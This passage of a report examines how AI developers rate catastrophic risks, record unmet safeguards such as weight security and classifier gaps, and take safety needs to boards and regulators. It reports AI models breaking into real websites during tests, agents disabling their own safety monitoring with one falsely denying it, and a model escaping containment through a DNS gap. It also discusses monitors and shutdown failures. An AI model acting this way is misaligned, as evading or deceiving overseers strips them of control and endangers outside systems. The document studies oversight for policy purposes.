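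The parts of Anthropic's argument are not independent either. Much of it rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic relies on not having seen severe misalignment, but it would expect to see it only if models can't conceal it. To argue against such confidence, thezvi points to tests in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs. In three incidents models broke into real websites, and Anthropic found out only after similar events at OpenAI prompted a review. Those models were not hiding, so the episode mostly counts against the claim that Anthropic would notice.

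As thezvi also points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A rise from "very low" to "low" could therefore be a doubling or a hundredfold increase, whereas each step on Britain's National Risk Register is roughly a fivefold increase in likelihood. The rating still moved despite the company's own arguments, which is useful evidence that incidents can change it.

### METR's reviews

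METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed some of these judgements with access to unpublished Anthropic material. It agreed with the rating for sabotage. In its review of an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR found that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Some of its confidence also came from weeks of public use without a major incident, which is evidence a company doesn't have before it releases a model.

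METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" that the catastrophic risk was very low. Anthropic had devoted about 45 pages to sabotage and five to automated research, and part of its evidence was a staff survey that METR found weak. METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, keeps the finding. METR's objection to the argument does not show that the risk was high.

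The August report has more evidence on this threat. Anthropic collected technical problems that its staff had already solved and tested whether models could diagnose the causes. It thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model able to replace its researchers. Mythos 5, its most capable released model at the time, scored 50.3%, and an unreleased one called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The test compares measured scores with a threshold set in advance, but outsiders can't check the problems or whether 85% is the right threshold. Anthropic's clearest older tests no longer register improvements because recent models do too well on them. Anthropic also reports that AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

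Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so the requirement depends on the judgement that METR found poorly supported. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but had not requested one for the August report by the time it came out. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research institute, welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

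### Numerical thresholds

Chemical plants and dams have limits stated as probabilities, and some researchers want the same for AI. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguish a capability threshold from a *risk threshold*, which states directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might bar a model from raising the likelihood of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise setting risk thresholds, using them to choose capability thresholds, and for now basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

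The objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes, attackers adapt, and a new model can make last year's estimate useless. Anthropic writes in its August report that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood.

Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 0.0001 expected mass-casualty attacks a year, or one in 10,000 years. Analysts think that between one and 100 groups a year will seriously attempt one, and that the model raises each group's chance of success by between 0.02 and 0.5 percentage points. The model then adds between 0.0002 and 0.5 expected attacks a year. The top of the range is 2,500 times the bottom, but even the bottom is twice the limit, so the company needs better safeguards whichever figure is right. If the model's effect could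 be as small as 0.005 percentage points, the bottom of the range would be half the limit, and the calculation would not show whether the company needed better safeguards.

Companies could therefore publish ranges now, and use them for a decision only when the whole range falls on one side of the limit. Ranges would also reveal disagreements hidden by verbal ratings. A company's experts could all sign a report in which a risk is rated "very low" even if half of them mean one in 1,000 a year and the other half mean one in a million. One in 1,000 is five times the British limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people, and the catastrophes in these reports could kill far more.

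A published figure might look more certain than it is, or a company might adjust its assumptions until it passed. Companies can adjust capability thresholds too, as the change to the novel weapons test suggests. A figure at least has to come with assumptions that a reviewer such as METR can challenge one by one.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Several groups have graded the companies' frameworks. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published scores for twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52%.

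The most common gaps included having no numerical limit on the risk a company would tolerate, no named capability at which it would pause development, and no systematic way to look for unknown risks. The first partly reflects SaferAI's own preference for numerical limits, and a company that thinks it can't estimate the probabilities loses marks for saying so. The lack of a systematic search for unknown risks is harder to excuse, because a company that starts from three or four categories can miss risks outside them, as Britain's planners did when they had no entry for a severe pandemic other than influenza.

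The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of independent experts grades the companies on areas such as current harms and information sharing as well as their safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, all received grades in the D range.

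Both exercises rank Anthropic and OpenAI near the top, but they rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. Both also came out before Anthropic's Risk Reports and before OpenAI gave any model a Critical rating.

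## How AI developers record safeguards that fall short

The outside graders can score only what companies disclose, and companies mostly describe safeguards that work. None of the large AI developers publishes its risk register, and the nearest public substitutes are policies, lists of goals and accounts of incidents. Most of these lack some of the fields in the school's entry for its leaking roof, usually the owner and the cost.

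### Two columns in Anthropic's policy

The clearest admission of a shortfall is a table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that lists the company's own plan for each capability threshold beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Where the recommendations go beyond the plan, Anthropic has named a mitigation that it thinks necessary but does not promise to provide.

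The two columns nearly match for known chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. They differ most at two other thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend its existing protections to more uses of its models, identify the likeliest routes to an attack and advise policymakers | A strong argument that even well-funded groups could not reliably get round the safeguards or steal the model |
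| Automated research and development | Security research projects, central logs of AI development that AI searches for problems, alignment tests, better in-house attacks on its own safeguards, and outside review | The same argument for groups that leading states support, plus controls on malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive |

Both recommendations would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which Anthropic does not promise in its own plan. The phrase refers to how well a company protects its *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers without the company's filters or monitoring, so most of the other safeguards depend on nobody stealing the weights.

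*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
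| 4 | The most capable state agencies, in their routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, aims lower than RAND's level 4. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, it amended a footnote in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a foreign state, from the standard's scope. The footnote previously excluded explicitly only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 already includes some insiders, so Anthropic's standard may fall short of that level too.

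Under the original policy, a shortfall like this could have stopped work, because Anthropic had committed, according to GovAI, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, the shortfall has appeared only as a difference between two columns, with no owner, cost estimate or date. Anthropic's reason is that it would lose too much by acting alone, which is the same reason the coach firms had for not fitting seat belts.

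That argument applies more strongly to a pause than to security. A developer that protects its weights keeps its model from thieves whatever its competitors do. The benefit is small only if thieves could get an equally good model elsewhere, which they can't if the developer has the best one. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its industry recommendations, and delay development if necessary.

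The gap became more pressing on 10 November, when Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold by itself, though the assessment is uncertain. Under its own table, Anthropic should therefore have something like level 4 security.

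### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) adds the dates that the policy table lacks. A companion page, *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), keeps the original wording and target date of each goal after the company completes or changes it. American federal agencies similarly keep the first completion date in their plans of action.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
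| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Propose AI policies to governments | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July |
| List the parts of a highly isolated research environment, with costs and timelines | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", but with little work on physical security |
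| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Check systematically that training follows Claude's constitution, the company's published principles for the model | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Find weaknesses in its biological weapons filters better than outside bug hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

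Anthropic moved the date for the isolated environment because it wanted the same people to work on general security improvements first. Few registers record such trade-offs, which are more useful than a new date alone. Anthropic wrote in the same update that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed", so the fix might arrive after the hazard. In October, it reported that it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its staff, but had put other work ahead of the physical controls. The archive lists the goal as completed, so readers have to check the update to learn about the missing part.

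Anthropic came closest to missing its constitution goal. It ran a check over a sample of its training data, found nothing that its existing reviews had not caught, and stopped running the check routinely. It also tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it had intended. Dropping the check is sensible if it was redundant, but it may have found nothing new because it was poor at detecting problems. Anthropic could test this by planting bad examples in the sample and seeing whether the check flags them.

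The last goal in the table was a clear success. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with bug hunters who had competed for rewards between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. This makes the company better at finding holes, but it also suggests that an attacker with a similar tool could find them faster than the bug hunters did.

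The remaining goals are due after they are needed. In the Roadmap, Anthropic says AI could plausibly dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have accomplished most of its goals by then. The November filing moved that point earlier. Two relevant goals, for comprehensive internal monitoring and automated investigation of attacks, are due on 1 January 2027. The main security goal is due on 1 July 2027 and requires a "strong majority" of listed improvements, so Anthropic could meet it with the hardest items still open. The public Roadmap gives no date for level 4.

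The Roadmap also doesn't give each goal an owner or a budget. Under the policy, one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees everything, including whether the work has enough resources. Unlike the school's register, the Roadmap records how confident the company is that it will succeed. For example, Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in the bug-hunting goal.

Anthropic can also change the goals. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it, but thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these are "public goals" and not commitments. Anthropic has previously loosened a rule after missing a deadline. In the policy's first year, it finished a set of model tests three days after the three-month limit. It disclosed this, and in the next version of the policy it extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.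 The delay was trivial, and six months may be the better interval, but readers can judge that only because Anthropic published the lapse together with the change.

### Eleven months without a biological weapons filter

Goals and plans cover weaknesses that a company knows about. The largest gap Anthropic has disclosed was one it had not noticed.

Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers were inactive until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and judge their answers. According to The Next Web's account of the company's August Risk Report, about 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

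The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the company's ordinary monitoring had no records to check. Anyone looking for misuse had to search the raw conversations.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers described in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example in *red-teaming*, where people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

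To find out whether anybody had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the humans had typed in the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms.
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming.
- 62 had neither explanation.

Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

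The conclusion is plausible, but staff read the smallest share of the conversations where an attacker could most easily have hidden. Someone who took a red-teaming job in order to ask about pathogens would have produced conversations that looked like red-teaming, and staff read fewer than one in twelve of those. If 35 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a one in twenty chance of missing all of them. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag, which Anthropic could estimate by mixing in known examples.

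The discovery led Anthropic to correct its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", because the February report had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic also said the episode made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

Nobody could have recorded this gap in the register, because nobody knew about it. Someone might have found it by listing every route through which people reach the models and regularly sending a forbidden test question through each one to check that the filter blocked it.

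A second failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used it outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models at the time, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

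The August report also covers lapses in training and supervision. According to thezvi, these include training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and one case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored.

### OpenAI's reports and incidents

OpenAI's main record of its safeguards is the *Safeguards Report*, which its Preparedness Framework requires once a model reaches the High level. The report must describe how severe harm could happen, match each pathway to the controls meant to prevent it, and give evidence that the controls work. It must also assess the residual risk and state any notable limits of the information. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group uses the report to recommend whether to release the model, and the public sees summaries in the documents that accompany a release.

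This design is closer to an engineer's hazard analysis than anything in Anthropic's policy table, because it ties each safeguard to a particular route to harm. But its purpose is to support one decision. If a safeguard is weak, the group should ask for a better one or a narrower release, so the framework doesn't need a list of repairs that can wait.

| Field | Anthropic's policy table | Anthropic's Roadmap | OpenAI's Safeguards Report |
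|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One officer for the whole policy | None for each goal | Not required |
| Cost | None | None, though some changes of date name the competing work | Not required |
| Due date | None | Original and revised dates | Not required |
| Safeguards in place meanwhile | Yes | In outline | Yes, for each route to harm |

OpenAI also publishes accounts of agents that misbehaved. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19, most of them about events in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Some disclosures came late. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

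The cases OpenAI described on 20 October matter most here because the safeguard itself failed. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that in two recent cases agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. In a risk register, the weakness would have to be recorded as "unknown". Until OpenAI can identify it, the only reliable compensating measure is to put the monitoring where agents cannot change it.

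### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind uses the same RAND levels as Anthropic. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends level 2 for a model that gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could fully automate AI research. It presents these as the minimum for the whole field, and says that Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's two columns make the same distinction, but Google's framework does not list what Google will do regardless of other developers. It also does not say which level Google has reached, so readers cannot measure the shortfall.

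Meta's Frontier AI Framework calls for protecting the company's most dangerous models from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This standard resembles the British duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, except that Meta, not a court, decides what is practicable.

Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed since July that models under test took unplanned or forbidden actions, with some reaching the internet and breaking into sites. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) covers Meta's case, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) covers Google's. These accounts describe single events. The Next Web found that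 no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards when Anthropic's August report came out, so the length of Anthropic's list of failures is poor evidence that its safeguards are worse.

### What cause goes on the record

Anthropic's own test incidents show why the weakness field matters. In three of them, models that were supposed to be in a simulation broke into real organisations' systems. In a letter of 10 August, members of Congress asked Anthropic to explain the incidents (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). According to Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked this back. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because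 the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The repair depends on how the developer describes the weakness. If the risk entry describes a badly configured network, correcting a setting is enough to close it. But if it describes models ignoring signs that they may be harming real people, the entry stays open until training changes, and the corrected setting is only a compensating measure.

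### Redactions and internal registers

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact a Risk Report for legal reasons, or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees see the full version. The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", between the appendices on protection levels and on the security of model weights.

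Outside reviewers see evidence that the public does not, but they can't always share it. METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research using a version with five passages that the public did not see (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). Its autumn study went much further into Anthropic's data, but more of the evidence was hidden from readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them.

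Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster.

The second reason is a good one for redacting research methods, but it doesn't cover every redaction. Mythos 5 reviewed the draft of the August report with access to internal messages and documents. It criticised Anthropic for entirely redacting one of the incidents most informative about the models' alignment, when the company could have published an abstract version. It also wrote that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that one section was more reassuring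 than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not have time to address them in more detail. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own model and so hardly an independent reviewer, which makes its criticism of the company notable.

A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about the test incidents. They include which models and what period its search of past test runs covered, whether it could now say there were no other incidents, and how close one model came to obtaining funds.

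Companies evidently keep internal lists of weaknesses. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said delaying the next model had let the company move staff to security and fix over 18,000 issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Readers can't tell how much safer the systems are without knowing how many issues remain and how serious they are. England's hospitals publish the cost of the repairs they have not made, which is more useful to anyone deciding whether to provide funding.

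Critics disagree about how much credit the disclosures deserve. thezvi had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but now calls them a welcome surprise because Anthropic revealed alarming things it didn't have to, provided it isn't silently omitting the worst. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this now, but an outside reviewer with access to the internal register could compare a random sample of its serious entries with the published report.

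Disclosure to investors may be stricter, because shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus. As Zinner shows, Anthropic warned in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. In its 10 November filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the automated-research threshold, but did not name the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

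## How AI developers take unmet safety needs to boards and governments

Investors read about shortfalls like these after a company's executives have decided to carry on. By then, the company has judged the remaining risk acceptable and decided how many people and chips to devote to reducing it. At the largest developers, the same executives often make both decisions.

### OpenAI's advisory group

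OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reviews each new model's tests and safeguards. The group judges the residual risk, then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards. It can also recommend longer-term investments that future models will need, so it is the natural place to raise an unfunded mitigation.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't hold up a release. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designate makes every final decision, accepts any residual risk and provides the resources for safeguards. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group.

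The advantage of this arrangement is that the person who accepts the risk can also pay for the fix or stop the work, so nobody has to send a request upward and wait months for an answer, as the American base with the weak gate had to. But the person who accepts a risk should also have little to gain from keeping any one activity on schedule, and a chief executive has a great deal to gain from a release.

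The board's Safety and Security Committee is the main check on this. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its process also puts the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, above the advisory group. But the framework does not require the committee's approval at any capability level, even Critical. In the American military, by contrast, a High risk always needs the signature of a top acquisition official.

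The advisory group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework doesn't set a minimum number of staff for the work, so outsiders can't use it to judge whether the company still has enough.

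### Anthropic's board and trust

At Anthropic, specialists draft each Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only when marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Suppose five developers have similar models, and access to any one of them would give a terrorist group a 1% chance of a successful attack each year. If four developers keep selling theirs, the fifth adds no further danger, so its marginal risk is zero. Each of the five can truthfully make the same calculation, and the 1% risk remains. An executive could use that calculation to leave a safeguard unfunded indefinitely, so it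 makes sense to require approval from the board and the Trust as well.

The rule's weakness is that who must approve a report depends on the kind of argument it makes, not the size of the risk. If a report rates a catastrophic risk as "low" without relying on rivals' behaviour, the chief executive and the officer can approve it alone, even if its reasoning is as thin as METR found in the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic's policy also doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role. Military programme managers have a similar incentive to rate a hazard one level lower and so avoid needing a more senior signature.

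OpenAI's framework also allows for marginal risk. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The framework doesn't require the board to approve the change.

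The Trust's main power is over Anthropic's board. Trust members have no financial stake in the company, and they elect a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can remove those directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Replacing directors takes time, so the Trust's power is better suited to a lasting disagreement than to an imminent release decision.

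### Google DeepMind's councils

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a response plan when a model reaches a warning level, and internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve it. The September 2025 version requires a *safety case*, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level. The release can go ahead only if the appropriate governance body finds the argument adequate.

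Google's councils can refuse a plan, whereas OpenAI's group can only advise against one. But the councils are part of the company, and its framework gives no separate role to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | In-house specialists | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils |
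| Role of the board | A committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them | Receives every report, and must approve those that rely heavily on marginal risk | No separate step |
| Who must see that safeguards get resources | Chief executive or a designee | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified |

### Computing power for safety

Safety teams often need computing power more than money. They test and monitor models on the same chips that the company uses to train new models and serve customers, so time spent on safety work leaves less for those other uses.

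In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on keeping future superhuman AI under control, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%.

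The pledge would have been hard to check even if OpenAI had kept it, because OpenAI published neither the starting figure nor a yearly account of what the team had used. A company with 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,000 units three years later could have met the pledge by using 20 units, or 2% of the later total.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI gave up computing time more visibly. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then restarted the work piece by piece. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused *reinforcement learning* for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller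 ones. When it moved paused projects into more secure environments, it moved safety and alignment work first.

The company reported high costs and delays. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing power used to investigate the break-in alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

The new monitoring is a continuing cost. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the run.

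OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If all the company's chips are already busy, it can do only about 83 units of monitored work for every 100 it did before (100 ÷ 1.2). A pause ends after two weeks, but the monitoring will compete with research in every future budget. The extra computing power is also much less than the 2023 pledge may suggest, because the 20% applies only to the monitored work. If that work took up 30% of the company's chips, the monitors would need another 6%.

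On 20 September a model in a restricted training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to consult an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it. OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models.

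The monitors worked, but the shutdown mechanism, which should take few resources to run, failed. More computing power would not have helped, but staff could have found the fault beforehand by triggering a false alarm.

Developers could publish how much computing power their safety teams requested and how much the teams received. This would make the competition for chips visible without revealing their research. If the teams requested 50 units and received 30, the unfunded need would be 20 units.

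### What companies must report to governments

OpenAI announced its pauses voluntarily, but companies must report other things by law or under codes they have signed. The main deadlines are short.

| Rule | What the company reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
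| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the European code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including why it considers the risks acceptable.

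Under California's law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face and the escape in September would probably not count. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company could plausibly argue that most of the incidents of 2026 met neither definition.

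OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet these rules, describes a response plan for deciding which incidents the company must report. It also commits OpenAI to recording why it accepted a model's risks and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. This is better than many waivers, including those for the shuttle's seals, because a later reviewer can check whether those conditions have arisen.

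California's SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its governance framework, but the rule about halting development at a Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, so the state would probably find it harder to penalise a breach of that rule. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) also lists a compliance framework separate from its scaling policy. One criticism in thezvi's account is that this framework contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The maximum civil penalty under the law is $1 million per violation, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate one incident.

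Of these rules, the European code deals most directly with unfunded mitigations. Companies that sign it agree that their management will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, to the people responsible for managing risk. A safety team short of chips could cite this commitment when requesting more, but the code doesn't define "appropriate". OpenAI gives responsibility for European compliance to its Irish subsidiary, whose directors may have little influence over how the parent company allocates chips.

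Legislators can also question companies, though companies can give incomplete answers. Rep. Casar's office complained in its follow-up letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not released the logs of its test incidents or addressed how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorised environment.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

AI developers mostly ask governments for rules that would also bind their competitors, not for money. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree safety standards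 and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The companies need government help to make the agreement because competition law restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". TechSpot reports that his call has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

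In September, OpenAI also called for international standards to solve what it described as collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the UN Security Council that industry and governments develop a safety standard together, and Amodei supported the idea by video, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

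The two most important governments, those of the US and China, did not welcome the proposed slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Trump softened in early November, saying "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

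Critics also distrust the developers making these requests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that when Anthropic called for a slower race, it was in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting everyone's rate of progress would tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason for officials to write the rules and to question the version the companies prefer, but it doesn't change how large the danger is.

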